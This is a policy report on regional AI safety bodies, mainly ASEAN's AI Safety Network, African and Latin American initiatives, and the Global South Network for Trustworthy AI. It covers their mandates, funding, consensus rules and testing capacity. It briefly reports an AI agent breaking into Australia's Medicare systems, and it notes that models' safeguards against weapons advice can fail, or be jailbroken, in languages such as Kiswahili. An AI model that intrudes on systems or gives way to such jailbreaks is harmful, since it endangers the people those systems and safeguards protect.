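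### What the leaders agreed

The declaration opens with the leaders' "shared interest in unlocking the significant potential" of AI while reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025). CADE, a project that follows digital policy on behalf of civil-society groups, describes the clauses more fully in *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The risks it lists are misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms, and uneven technical capacity among the members. These are closer to the daily work of a Southeast Asian ministry than the biological weapons and loss of control that the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits focused on. At the same October meeting, the leaders commended a separate declaration on cybercrime and online scams.

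The network is voluntary and non-binding. Members keep their full sovereignty, and ASEAN leaders only encourage them to align with regional principles and international standards. Vietnam, for example, could join a training programme but stay out of a shared test without breaking any commitment.

The network supports two existing ASEAN bodies, the ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting and the Working Group on AI Governance. It can bring experts together, advise on policy and promote good practice, but the officials and ministers above it still make the decisions.

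The network's tasks are to share knowledge, coordinate research, encourage cooperation between disciplines, and support national and regional safeguards. Coordinating research means relying on others to do it, and CADE does not list model testing among the network's tasks.

The possible partners that the leaders named for the network include other ASEAN bodies, Dialogue Partners (outside states or organisations with formal standing relations with ASEAN, such as the United States, China and Japan), development partners, civil society, universities and companies. CADE concludes that the declaration gives civil society a clear role in the network's governance. This seems to overstate that role, because the governing council in the current plan consists of senior officials, and a group that officials may consult has much less influence than one with a seat on the council.

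The leaders left the hardest tasks to their digital ministers, who have to define how the network will operate and find a "sustainable funding model". Malaysia, as lead proponent, had to coordinate the next steps and bring the ministers a formal proposal.

The network's development will depend heavily on how it is funded. The ASEAN Secretariat in Jakarta runs on equal annual contributions from the member states. If the ministers copied that rule, Timor-Leste and Laos would pay as much as Singapore, and the budget would be limited by what the poorest members were willing to spend. Malaysia could pay most of the costs as host, but the other governments might then see the secretariat as a Malaysian office. Outside partners could also pay, but this would affect the network's priorities.

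ASEAN writes binding agreements when its members want them. In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, Kao (2026) described the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement as legally binding and region-wide, and expected the members to sign it in the Philippines in November 2026. The agreement also covers AI, but it probably would not give the safety network stronger powers. In SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026), Philippine trade undersecretary Allan Gepty explained that AI agreements among the members usually count as economic and technical cooperation, such as training workers. The members would have to negotiate specific programmes after the agreement took effect.

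### Whether the network includes Timor-Leste

ASEAN admitted Timor-Leste as its eleventh member at the summit where it adopted the declaration. Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of digital regulation, lists only the other ten states as implementers in its entry *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network*.

The official texts suggest that Timor-Leste can take part in the network. The leaders adopted the declaration as "the Member States", and its opening does not list them by name. In the chair's statement from the summit (ASEAN, 2025), they welcomed Timor-Leste's full participation in "all ASEAN meetings and mechanisms". They also encouraged it to finish joining ASEAN's treaties and other instruments, but a voluntary network has no treaty to ratify. The tracker's list may reflect the membership before Timor-Leste joined.

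Timor-Leste has since joined at least one regional discussion of AI safety, a ministerial roundtable with China in Nanning on 17 September 2026 attended by officials from all eleven ASEAN members, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam proposes three areas of AI cooperation between ASEAN and China* (2026). Timor-Leste's larger difficulty will be finding officials with the time and training to use the network. ASEAN's 2026–2030 work plan for narrowing development gaps includes targeted training for the country, according to the chair's statement from the May summit in Cebu (ASEAN, 2026).

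### The Kuala Lumpur office and its timetable

The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) describes the planned institution in the most detail of any public source. A secretariat at the headquarters in Malaysia would run the network's operations, and a governing council of senior officials from the member states would set its strategic direction. This arrangement is common for intergovernmental offices and would keep the staff under the governments' control. The secretariat would probably need the council's support to publish an unflattering test of a member's favoured national model.

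The opening has been delayed by most of a year. In August 2025, Kao looked forward to the network's formal establishment by early 2026. After the October summit, Gobind promised that the headquarters would open early in 2026, according to The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025). The business council expected Malaysia to present a formal proposal with institutional and operational details to the digital ministers in Hanoi in January 2026, with the headquarters to follow once they endorsed it.

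According to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026), Gobind announced that the ministers in Hanoi had endorsed the declaration, which their heads of government had already adopted in October, and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. His statement, as reported, gave no budget or opening date and did not mention a detailed operating plan. The ministers may have approved such a plan without announcing it, but the later delay makes it more likely that they had left part of it unsettled.

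By May, the network's planned launch had moved to late in the year. Kao (2026), in *Opening Remarks, China-ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Center*, told an audience in Beijing that the network "will be established late this year". He repeated in Shanghai on 18 July that ASEAN would formally establish it within the year. He did not explain the delay or mention staff, a budget or a work plan in either speech.

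Meanwhile, the Philippines had taken over the chair with its own list of 19 priorities. The leaders' statement from Cebu highlights AI as a tool for small businesses and health services. On 15 November, at their Manila summit, the leaders adopted a declaration on AI-powered growth for micro, small and medium enterprises, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*. It encourages cheaper AI tools, better digital infrastructure and training for entrepreneurs. Under the declaration, members should also strengthen voluntary governance frameworks and adopt international standards for areas such as cybersecurity and human oversight.

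The same officials could work on a small-business programme and a safety network, which do not compete directly. But each new chair has its own project to finish, and the previous chair's project no longer has the annual deadline that helped move it forward. After the Manila summit, Kao still had six weeks to meet his latest target date. Even if he meets it, ASEAN AI Safe will have gone its first year without a published programme.

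### How eleven governments reach a common position

ASEAN makes decisions by consultation and consensus. A proposal can go ahead without every member's active support, as long as no member objects firmly enough to block it. If officials cannot agree, the ASEAN Charter lets the members' leaders decide how to proceed. The Charter also allows some members to carry out economic commitments before others, a formula diplomats call "ASEAN minus X", but only if there is a consensus to use it.

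Consensus is hard to reach even when each member is likely to agree. If each of the eleven members independently accepts a clause with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them accept it is about 31%. With ten members it was about 35%. Under majority voting, the same clause would pass more than 99.9% of the time, because six governments would have to object to block it. To give a clause a 90% chance under consensus, the drafters would need wording that each member accepts with a probability of about 0.99.

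Real positions are not independent, and this can greatly change the clause's chance of passing. If all eleven governments always take the same side, they accept the clause together 90% of the time. But if each refuses one time in ten, their refusals could also be spread so that at least one government objects every time and the clause never passes. Something like this could happen with a clause on security cooperation if any wording that pleased one group of governments was unacceptable to another.

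A more realistic case lies between these extremes. Suppose that four clauses in five are harmless, and each member accepts them with probability 0.99. The fifth concerns a sensitive subject, and each member accepts it with probability 0.54. The average probability is still 0.9, but all eleven members accept about 72% of clauses instead of 31%. Almost every clause that passes is harmless. ASEAN can therefore produce many joint texts and still have great difficulty agreeing on the few points that divide its members.

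ASEAN governments influence one another by talking before meetings, and a small delegation without an AI specialist may wait to see what Singapore or Indonesia thinks. They also trade support across subjects, so a government might accept a clause on AI in return for help on fisheries. Members' outside ties also matter, including links to Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on technology supply chains, and to WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China initiated.

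The calculation also treats the clause as fixed, whereas negotiators can rewrite it. A draft might, for example, require every member to report a serious AI incident to the Kuala Lumpur secretariat within three days. If one government worries about embarrassment, another about secrets, and a third has nobody to write the report, the drafters can change "must" to "may", remove the deadline and add "as appropriate". All eleven members could then accept the clause, but it would no longer require any of them to report anything. ASEAN AI Safe is voluntary, as one would expect from this kind of bargaining, though the drafts that would show how the negotiations went are not public.

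Only five of ASEAN's eleven members endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, even though it imposed no obligations. Members were acting as individual states and had no duty to agree on a common position first. A working secretariat could at least have circulated the Indian draft and asked each government for its view, which would have helped those that had no official following the negotiations.

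### Japan's partnership and other outside money

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, met ASEAN leaders in Manila on 17 November 2026, two days after their own meeting there, and highlighted the launch of a Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership. The partnership aims to address emerging risks from the rapid development of AI, according to the Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI*. It involves exchanging information and good practice, according to *Япония и страны АСЕАН осудили политику экономического принуждения* (2026), in which the Russian news site 72news.ru relayed a report from the Japanese agency Kyodo. Neither article gives a budget or describes a role for the Kuala Lumpur secretariat.

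The summit covered much more than AI. Japan and ASEAN expressed concern over "economic coercion", and Takaichi promised to strengthen supply chains for critical minerals against arbitrary export restrictions, according to Anews' *ASEAN, Japan hold 29th summit in Manila, pledge stronger cooperation* (2026). 72news.ru connects Tokyo's concern to China's restrictions on rare-earth metal exports. An ASEAN government that wanted only the safety cooperation would therefore be accepting it from a partner with wider strategic aims.

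On 26 October 2025, the day ASEAN's leaders adopted their declaration, Japan proposed a "co-creation initiative" on AI. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists three parts: joint AI projects, help with national strategies and laws, and training. In January 2026, the ASEAN and Japanese digital ministers adopted a joint statement in Hanoi that Japan's minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, had proposed. According to The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI development initiative*, Hayashi said many countries wanted AI that reflected their own languages and cultures and did not make them too dependent on foreign systems. He and his Cambodian counterpart agreed to cooperate on a Khmer language model.

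Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published a list of areas for cooperation that includes an "ASEAN AI Safety Network Partnership Programme" for capacity building. Japan was therefore planning to work with the network before the network had an office. The list also connects ASEAN's expanded guide with the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 agreed in 2023 under Japan's presidency.

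Japan's support can build capacity. The big American developers have little commercial reason to serve Khmer speakers, so Cambodia may well get a better model with Japanese help than without it. Training officials in AI security is useful whichever country provides it. Japan's offer also meets an existing demand, since the members want AI in their own languages.

Japan is also promoting its own rules and companies. According to *Nhật Bản chủ động thúc đẩy hợp tác AI với ASEAN*, from the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV, Japanese officials held a session at an ASEAN AI summit to introduce the work of Japanese AI firms in the region, and Japan is promoting the Hiroshima Process there as part of its governance work. An official who learns AI governance from a course on the Hiroshima code gains useful skills, and will probably draw on that code when drafting a national policy.

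China is also connected to the network. In a speech in Beijing in May, at the opening of a China-ASEAN centre for the AI industry, Kao announced that ASEAN AI Safe could support the centre's work through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. He expected this to help develop a governance framework that reflects "shared consensus between ASEAN and China". He also urged the audience to move beyond governance principles and focus on developing and deploying AI at scale. That is an odd priority for a safety network to serve, although he was speaking at the opening of an industry centre.

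Southeast Asian governments also bring proposals to their partners. At the Nanning roundtable, Vietnam's deputy science minister, Hoàng Minh, suggested that ASEAN and China cooperate on safety research and testing and share risk assessment methods, with attention to local languages. His proposal was more specific about testing than anything in the published accounts of the Japanese partnership. Companies contribute too, as when Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, supported two ASEAN Foundation studies of the region's digital and AI readiness.

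Having several potential partners gives ASEAN some protection, because no single one can threaten to leave it with nothing. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, Japan envision joint AI development* summarised an article on the Singaporean site Fulcrum that described cooperation with Japan as an imperfect but practical buffer against US-China rivalry. 72news.ru reported that Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, called for an independent AI policy for ASEAN on the eve of the Japanese summit.

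The protection works only if ASEAN knows what it wants from each partner. If the network had published a work plan first, Japan could have chosen to fund the Khmer tests and China the sandbox, and both would have been funding ASEAN's priorities. Without a plan, a new secretariat is likely to run whatever programmes the partners offer, which will build some capacity, but mostly in the subjects that interest the partners. Member states could reduce this risk by paying for a few core staff in Kuala Lumpur themselves, so that those staff could turn down a poor offer without losing their jobs.

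### Compared with a testing institute

ASEAN AI Safe has a similar name to the bodies in the Institute Network, but its planned work is different. The table compares it with a typical national institute.

| | National AI safety institute | ASEAN AI Safe, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Tests models and studies their risks | Shares knowledge, coordinates research, supports training and safeguards |
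| Technical staff | Its own engineers, or people on loan from other agencies | None announced |
| Access to unreleased models | Some institutes have agreements with companies | None announced |
| Who directs it | One government | A council of senior officials from the member states |
| Power to make a company change a model | Usually none | None |

The two are most alike in the last row. Institutes mostly depend on companies' cooperation, and their influence comes from knowing things that others do not. An institute that finds a dangerous flaw can tell its government and the developer. ASEAN AI Safe could pass on such a finding, but would first have to get it from someone else.

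A new model might give harmful answers in Khmer that it would refuse to give in English. Singapore's institute has the engineers and software to test this, and Cambodia has the native speakers. The network could connect them, agree on how to grade the answers, and send the results to all eleven governments. The declaration would allow this, but nobody has announced funding for it, and Singapore could also contact Cambodia directly.

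The network would help less in an emergency like the Medicare breach in Australia. If an AI agent broke into a Philippine health portal, neither the developer nor the Philippine government would be required to inform the secretariat. If someone noticed the intrusion, a contact list and a habit of sharing warnings could still help Thailand or Malaysia check their own systems sooner.

Kao suggested that a sandbox would help test whether AI models comply with the rules, which would bring the network closer to testing than the tasks CADE describes. But a model can meet every requirement for handling customer data and still be able to help an attacker find flaws in a bank's software, so a sandbox would not replace the tests for dangerous capabilities that some safety institutes run.

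### The case for coordinating first

Malaysia defends the modest design by citing the differences among members. MyDIGITAL describes the network as collaborative and "inclusive by design", so countries at different stages can take part. Singapore helps lead international testing exercises, while other members are still training their first AI officials. If ASEAN had started with a regional testing laboratory, Singaporeans might have done most of the work, and the other governments would have received reports that few of their officials could check.

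The ASEAN Foundation's readiness studies support the concern about capacity. The first found uneven digital maturity and institutional capacity across the region, and gaps in cybersecurity and public trust, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026). The second looked at education in ten ASEAN members. Almost 90% of the Vietnamese students reported using generative AI, but only about a quarter had received formal training in it. Piti Srisangnam, the foundation's director, concluded that AI use was growing faster than "our systems' ability to guide it". Teaching schools and ministries to use existing systems safely would address this gap sooner than testing frontier models.

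Defenders also argue that, because ASEAN decides by consensus, a network with the power to inspect companies or demand reports might never have won approval from all eleven governments, leaving ASEAN with only its guides. Officials who have worked together on small tasks may later trust one another with test results and incident reports. The voluntary form also lets willing members start without waiting for the rest.

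One objection is that there is not yet much to coordinate. Singapore is the only ASEAN member in the Institute Network and has an experienced institute, but most of the other ten governments have none, so a regional body will do more teaching than coordinating. The delay also weakens the argument that coordination is the quick and easy first step. Coordination needs fewer engineers than testing, but it still needs a budget, a director and an agreed list of tasks, and the members spent more than a year on those.

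On balance, the defenders are right about the order. Malaysia could not have built a credible testing laboratory in one chairmanship, and most members need trained people before they can use what a laboratory produces. But their case depends on the secretariat soon having something specific to do. Collecting test questions in the region's languages would be a good start. The Institute Network's published exercises on languages and agents left out Indonesian, Khmer, Lao and Tetum, which is spoken in Timor-Leste. Native speakers could write these questions without a laboratory or access to unreleased models, and institutes elsewhere would have a reason to want the results.

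Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027 and could make such a project one of its priorities. It has the region's most experienced institute, which has already organised tests with other countries. But Singapore may be less eager to spend its year building a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur when its own institute already has a seat in the Institute Network, and some neighbours may not want it to write the tests for the whole region. Chairing ASEAN would also not give Singapore control of the funding decision, which would still need the agreement of all the digital ministers. Their meetings rotate separately from the chair, with Bangkok hosting during Malaysia's year and Hanoi during the Philippines'.

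## Networks in Africa, Latin America and across regions

Governments created ASEAN AI Safe and plan to have their officials direct it. In Africa and Latin America, governments have issued AI strategies and declarations, while universities and civil-society groups do much of the practical work on AI's risks. An intergovernmental body can negotiate for its members. A research network can start collecting evidence without waiting for dozens of governments to agree, but no government has to use the results.

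### The African Union's strategy and the Kigali declaration

The 55-member African Union (AU) released its Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024, after its Executive Council endorsed it in Ghana. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the strategy as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding regional agreement. Most of the strategy concerns development: using AI in business and government, building skills and infrastructure, and cooperating with companies and other countries. Reducing risk is one of its five areas.

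The strategy sorts risks into four groups. Environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres that strain water supplies. System-level risks include bias and poor data protection. Structural risks concern jobs, gender equality, intellectual property and unequal access to AI. Risks to African values include misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. In Okolo and Raji's account, none of the groups covers biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control, two of the main worries at the early summits.

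The AU depends on its members to carry out the strategy. Okolo and Raji count about 13 members that had national AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, leaving roughly three-quarters without either.

In April 2025, a summit in Kigali produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. It set a target of raising $60 billion for an Africa AI Fund from public, private and philanthropic sources. It also backed an Africa AI Council led by Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies. These plans are mainly about computing power, data, skills and investment. The council gives African governments another place to coordinate, but it does not test AI systems.

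### The African Hub in Cape Town

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is a university research centre, not an arm of the African Union. The University of Cape Town (UCT) launched it on 28 September 2025 with the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that works largely on Africa, according to UCT's *UCT launches African Hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025).

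Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office fund the Hub through AI4D, their joint programme on AI for development. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes the Hub as the programme's twelfth laboratory in sub-Saharan Africa and the first to specialise in policy and governance. The grant runs for several years, but IDRC's announcement does not give the amount.

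Jonathan Shock of UCT and Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center, co-lead the Hub. Adams was also a lead drafter of the AU strategy, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). That should help the Hub get AU officials to listen, although it cannot make them act.

The Hub officially covers AI safety (technical ways to make AI systems reliable) and security (defence against deliberate attacks). One of its major current projects is more social than technical: researchers hold "learning circles" with community organisations to classify and record the harms that AI causes to women and girls, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026). Such a register can pick up harms that laboratory researchers would not think to test for, but it is less useful for measuring how common those harms are, because many victims will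 not report them.

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security also trains people. Its web page, *About the Hub*, lists four master's students and one doctoral student in addition to honours students, and advertises fellowships and computing resources for outside researchers. A group of this size could probably test a released model in a few African languages, but it would struggle to run a ten-language exercise like the one Singapore's institute ran.

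The Global Center had already set out its priorities and a five-part action plan in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025). The paper covers risks including deepfakes, surveillance, cybercrime and threats to critical sectors, and argues that fragile institutions and dependence on foreign powers make them worse in Africa. The institutes that test frontier models also worry about cybercrime and attacks on critical sectors, so their agenda partly overlaps with the African one.

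### No regional safety body in Latin America

Latin America has no publicly documented regional body that tests AI models or runs an AI safety programme. Ministers from the region adopted a declaration on AI ethics in Santiago in October 2023, with support from UNESCO and the development bank CAF, and have met again since. Their work is closer to ASEAN's written guidance than to the work of a safety institute. Brazil can also raise AI in BRICS, but that group spans several continents and does not represent Latin America.

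The Centre for Communication Governance's *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* surveys countries with existing or upcoming AI safety institutes, including Brazil. Two Latin American civil-society organisations, ITS Rio in Brazil and Derechos Digitales, which began in Chile, belong to the Global South network described below, but neither can speak for a government.

The lack of a regional body matters most when a government buys AI from abroad. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* imagines a Latin American government that installs cameras and crime-prediction software bought on credit from a Chinese or Western consortium. When citizens' groups ask how often the system accuses the wrong person, officials answer that the code is a trade secret. Real governments face the same bargaining problem. A single city is unlikely to get a large vendor to open its system to auditors, but ten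 governments with the same clause in their contracts might.

A regional testing programme would be easier to start in Latin America than in Africa in one respect, because Spanish and Portuguese would reach most of the population. The Institute Network included neither language in its two largest published exercises. Quechua, Guaraní and other indigenous languages would need separate work, and models probably perform worse in them.

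### The Global South AI Safety Research Network

The Global South AI Safety Research Network launched on 20 February 2026 in a one-hour session at the New Delhi summit. That name appeared in the session's title, but the speakers called the network the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which has been its name since. The Institute Network had also dropped "safety" from its name two months earlier.

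Five organisations founded the network: Digital Futures Lab (an Indian research group), the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras (an Indian engineering university), the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. It has fifteen members, none of them governments. Most are research or civil-society organisations from India, Africa and Latin America. Another member, the Khazanah Research Institute, gives the network a contact in Malaysia, which will host ASEAN AI Safe. The members also include the Cognizant AI Lab, which belongs to a large American technology company.

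Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, gave the reasons for the network in a speech recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). She argued that many developing countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that local organisations see problems that laboratory tests miss. The network's self-assigned mandate is to assess how AI systems work in real use, build local ways of overseeing them, and argue for these countries' concerns in international forums.

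Aneja announced five flagship projects for the first year:

- **Multilingual benchmarks.** A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. Two members, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Indian data company Karya, are to help build these for languages other than English.
- **A taxonomy of gender-related harms.** The Global Center and the GxD Hub, which works on gender and digital technology, are to classify the harms, so that a database of incidents can record them consistently.
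- **Procurement guidance.** This should help governments turn test results into conditions for buying AI systems.
- **Evaluation methods.** ITS Rio is to help work out what good testing looks like in developing countries, starting with the effects of AI on labour markets.
- **Health information systems.** The network plans to examine whether current AI tools give doctors and other clinicians what they need.

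The benchmarks are the work most closely connected to the companies. Abhishek Singh, a senior official at India's AI Mission, told the session that frontier developers had just made two voluntary commitments in New Delhi, to share data on how people use their models and to work on multilingual benchmarks. He hoped the network would help put these into practice. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said that Karya, the Collective Intelligence Project and Microsoft's researchers had already built careful tests with a community in India, but that a global company needs such tests for thousands of languages and has to keep repeating them as its products change.

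Procurement may prove the most useful of the five. Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant complained at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe", so companies leave safety out of their financial plans. A health ministry in Ghana can refuse to buy a product that fails a test in Twi, even if it has no authority over the product's developer in California.

The gender taxonomy overlaps with the Hub's project in Cape Town. The Global Center is involved in both, so they could share one classification. Otherwise, researchers will find it hard to compare a report from Lagos with one from Chennai.

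The network has no public budget. India's AI Mission promised support, and Microsoft committed to invest in infrastructure and share data, according to Digital Watch's summary. The network needs usage data that only companies have, but it also wants its evaluations to be independent of industry. Outsiders will believe a result that favours Microsoft only if the network publishes who paid for each test.

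Its output since the launch has been modest. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), a newsletter from May, announced a Global South AI Safety Report and a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, but no finished benchmark or taxonomy. The report is meant to trace how AI is spreading, classify the harms specific to Global South countries, and identify where existing safety frameworks fall short. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, had suggested such a report at the launch, where he called the network "timely but also late". The language-technology researchers Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate chair the project.

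Digital Futures Lab hopes to publish the first edition before the Geneva summit in June 2027. A report that came out the week before would get attention but would probably be too late to change the summit's text, judging by New Delhi. Early spring would be a better deadline.

### Officials and campaigners across regions

The Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network is closer to governments. It brings together policymakers from Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda, along with a South African research council and the German development agency GIZ. The Global Center runs its secretariat. Members held a closed meeting in New Delhi on infrastructure, regulation and safety, and the discussions contributed to a document on cooperation among their countries. Indonesia's membership could link the network to ASEAN, although an Indonesian official in the network represents Indonesia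 and not ASEAN's ten other members.

The Global South Alliance campaigns on digital rights. Organisations from India, Brazil and Nigeria started it in 2022, and it now has 26 members across Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. In its submission to the UN dialogue, *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026), the alliance requested funding for multilingual evaluations, independent audits and regional testing facilities. Institutions in developing countries would run these and test AI systems before governments used them in areas such as welfare, health and policing. The alliance has no such facilities itself.

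### Harms that frontier tests miss

These organisations share a complaint about the international safety agenda. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) gives the fullest version. Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and serves on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which depend on where and how people use it. A model may pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still do harm in a country with different languages and weaker institutions.

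Her examples include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of loans and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal. She also cites the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found that machine translation had turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would not reveal that error, however well the testers ran it.

Speakers at the New Delhi launch gave similar cases. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described an advice service for pregnant women in Malawi. A woman whose waters have broken needs to get to a clinic, but the local phrase translates literally into English as throwing away water, so the system may miss the emergency. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, pointed out that a model with good Kiswahili may still not understand people in Nairobi, where many speak Sheng, a mixed urban slang.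 The Institute Network's tests in standard Kiswahili may therefore overstate how well a model will work for Nairobi teenagers.

Orembo also thinks that many safety rules assume working institutions exist. A company's transparency report is useful where journalists read it, a regulator investigates and a court can order compensation. Without these checks, the same report may change nothing. She therefore argues that Africa needs institutions that can produce evidence, as well as a seat at meetings where others present theirs. Since few African countries could afford a full institute, she proposes a shared one under the AU.

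The Institute Network's record partly supports Orembo. Kenya contributed to the joint exercises because its team had test material to supply, but its seat in the network allowed that material to be used. Orembo herself warns that countries outside the network lose influence over what it tests. A good set of Hausa test questions may have little effect if no major institute or developer runs them.

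Her AU institute would face the same difficulty as ASEAN AI Safe, with five times as many governments to satisfy. A few willing countries could start faster by paying for a testing team at the Hub or another existing laboratory and offering the team's results to the AU.

### Risks that cross borders

Orembo accepts that frontier risks deserve serious attention. Defenders of the current agenda would add that developing countries cannot keep these risks out by concentrating on local ones. A virus engineered with a model's help could reach Malawi by air whether or not Malawian clinics use AI. An AI agent can break into a foreign government's server, as happened in Australia's Medicare breach, and many poorer countries have fewer people monitoring their systems. If developers lost control of a powerful model, the effects would also spread beyond their own countries.

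Highly capable AI is a concern for poorer countries too. Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety, makes this case in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*.

Orembo's point about weak institutions strengthens the case for taking frontier risks seriously. A country with few intensive-care beds would suffer more from an engineered epidemic, just as a country without an appeals court suffers more from a faulty welfare system. Malawi would still contribute more by testing models' health advice in Chichewa, which hardly anyone else will do, than by testing models for biological danger. The larger institutes already test for biological danger, with specialists and early access that a new African laboratory would lack, and a second test of the same model would add little.

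The sensible division of labour is for developing countries to produce local evidence and insist on warnings from those who test frontier capabilities. However, no member of the Institute Network has promised to give such warnings. Governments would also need their own staff to act on them, above all in cybersecurity and public health.

Some tests serve both purposes. One example is the Institute Network's language exercise, which had weak jailbreaking results in Kiswahili. If a safeguard against weapons advice fails in Kiswahili, anyone in the world with a translation tool can exploit the gap. Native speakers in Nairobi or Dar es Salaam are well placed to find such gaps, and developers everywhere have a reason to close them.

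### Competition for staff and money

The two agendas are mostly funded from separate sources, as far as the published cases show. Development agencies pay for the Hub. IDRC, the British foreign ministry, Community Jameel and Google.org have also put more than 5 million Canadian dollars into the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, which studies which AI tools help people in low- and middle-income countries. Manifund's *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* seeks donations for a more technical safety fellowship in Cape Town. The organisers had money for six fellows and room for nine more, who would cost about $20,500 each, or $184,500 in total. Donors who support this fellowship out of concern about catastrophic risk might not otherwise have paid for an audit of a welfare system.

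Development budgets are limited, so British or Canadian officials could eventually have to choose between funding a register of gender harms and funding a cybersecurity team. But there is no evidence in these programmes that one has displaced the other.

Competition for experienced people is more likely. The Global Center, with a team of 13, co-leads the Hub, runs the Africa-Asia secretariat, helped to found the Global South network and compiles a worldwide index of responsible AI. The Cape Town fellowship lists it as a partner, together with UCT and ILINA. Every new network needs meetings, reports and supervisors, often from the same few organisations. At the New Delhi launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras noted that several networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate instead of competing.

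In the longer term, training should reduce the conflict. Someone who learns to write test questions, check translations and measure disagreement between graders can apply the same skills to maternal health or to jailbreaks. For now, the main shortage is of supervisors, so another fellowship helps both agendas only if it also pays people to teach the fellows. The Cape Town programme sets aside 9% of its budget for research managers' salaries.

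### The networks compared

Neither the African bodies nor ASEAN AI Safe has both a government mandate and a working test team. The organisations closest to testing have no government mandate.

| Body | Who belongs | Mandate | Funding | Testing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union, through its AI strategy | 55 member states | Non-binding guidance on AI | No dedicated testing budget announced | None announced |
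| Africa AI Council | Body under Smart Africa, an alliance of governments and companies | Coordinates AI development | The related $60 billion fund is a target | None announced |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | UCT and the Global Center | Research, training and policy advice | Canada and the UK; amount not public | Small research group with some computing resources |
| Latin American regional safety body | Does not exist | None | None | None at regional level |
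| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | 15 organisations, no governments | Evaluation, local oversight and advocacy | No public budget; offers of help from India's AI Mission and Microsoft | Through its members; shared benchmarks planned |
| Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network | Policymakers from seven countries, with research and aid bodies | Exchange on policy | No public budget | None announced |
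| Global South Alliance | 26 civil-society organisations | Advocacy on digital rights | No public budget | None; asks others to fund it |
| ASEAN AI Safe | Southeast Asian governments | Non-binding; shares knowledge, coordinates research and supports safeguards | Not settled in public | None announced |

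## How a regional position reaches a global text

Regional bodies have no vote at the AI summits, and most have no seat. Their members' demands get into a summit text only if someone involved in the drafting proposes them in time.

### How hosts and officials draft a text

The host government writes a first draft and sends it to the governments it has invited. Their officials propose changes, the host revises the draft, and leaders or ministers endorse the result at the summit.

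A regional body has its best chance to influence a global text before the first draft exists, when it can give the host a document to cite. In the Paris statement of February 2025, the Élysée listed the African Union's AI strategy among the existing initiatives that participants acknowledged, alongside the work of the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe. The list did not include ASEAN's guide on AI governance, published a year earlier.

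While officials negotiate, a regional secretariat can collect its members' comments and send the host a single amendment. A host can ignore a request from Laos more easily than the same request from eleven governments. ASEAN AI Safe had no office to collect and combine comments when India's revised draft circulated in February 2026.

A regional body can also endorse the finished text. The African Union Commission, the AU's executive arm, is on the Élysée's list of endorsers of the Paris text, along with the EU. The AU Commission is not on the New Delhi list, and ASEAN is on neither list.

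If governments cannot agree, the host can publish its own account of the talks. France, which holds the G7 presidency in 2026, wanted the seven governments to form a group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held two ministerial meetings on the plan in September and October, but the United States would not join a common statement, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a Politico report. France then issued a summary in its own name that mentioned the possible group. A regional body on good terms with a host could get a demand into such a summary without winning over every government, but the demand would carry less weight because nobody else had agreed to it.

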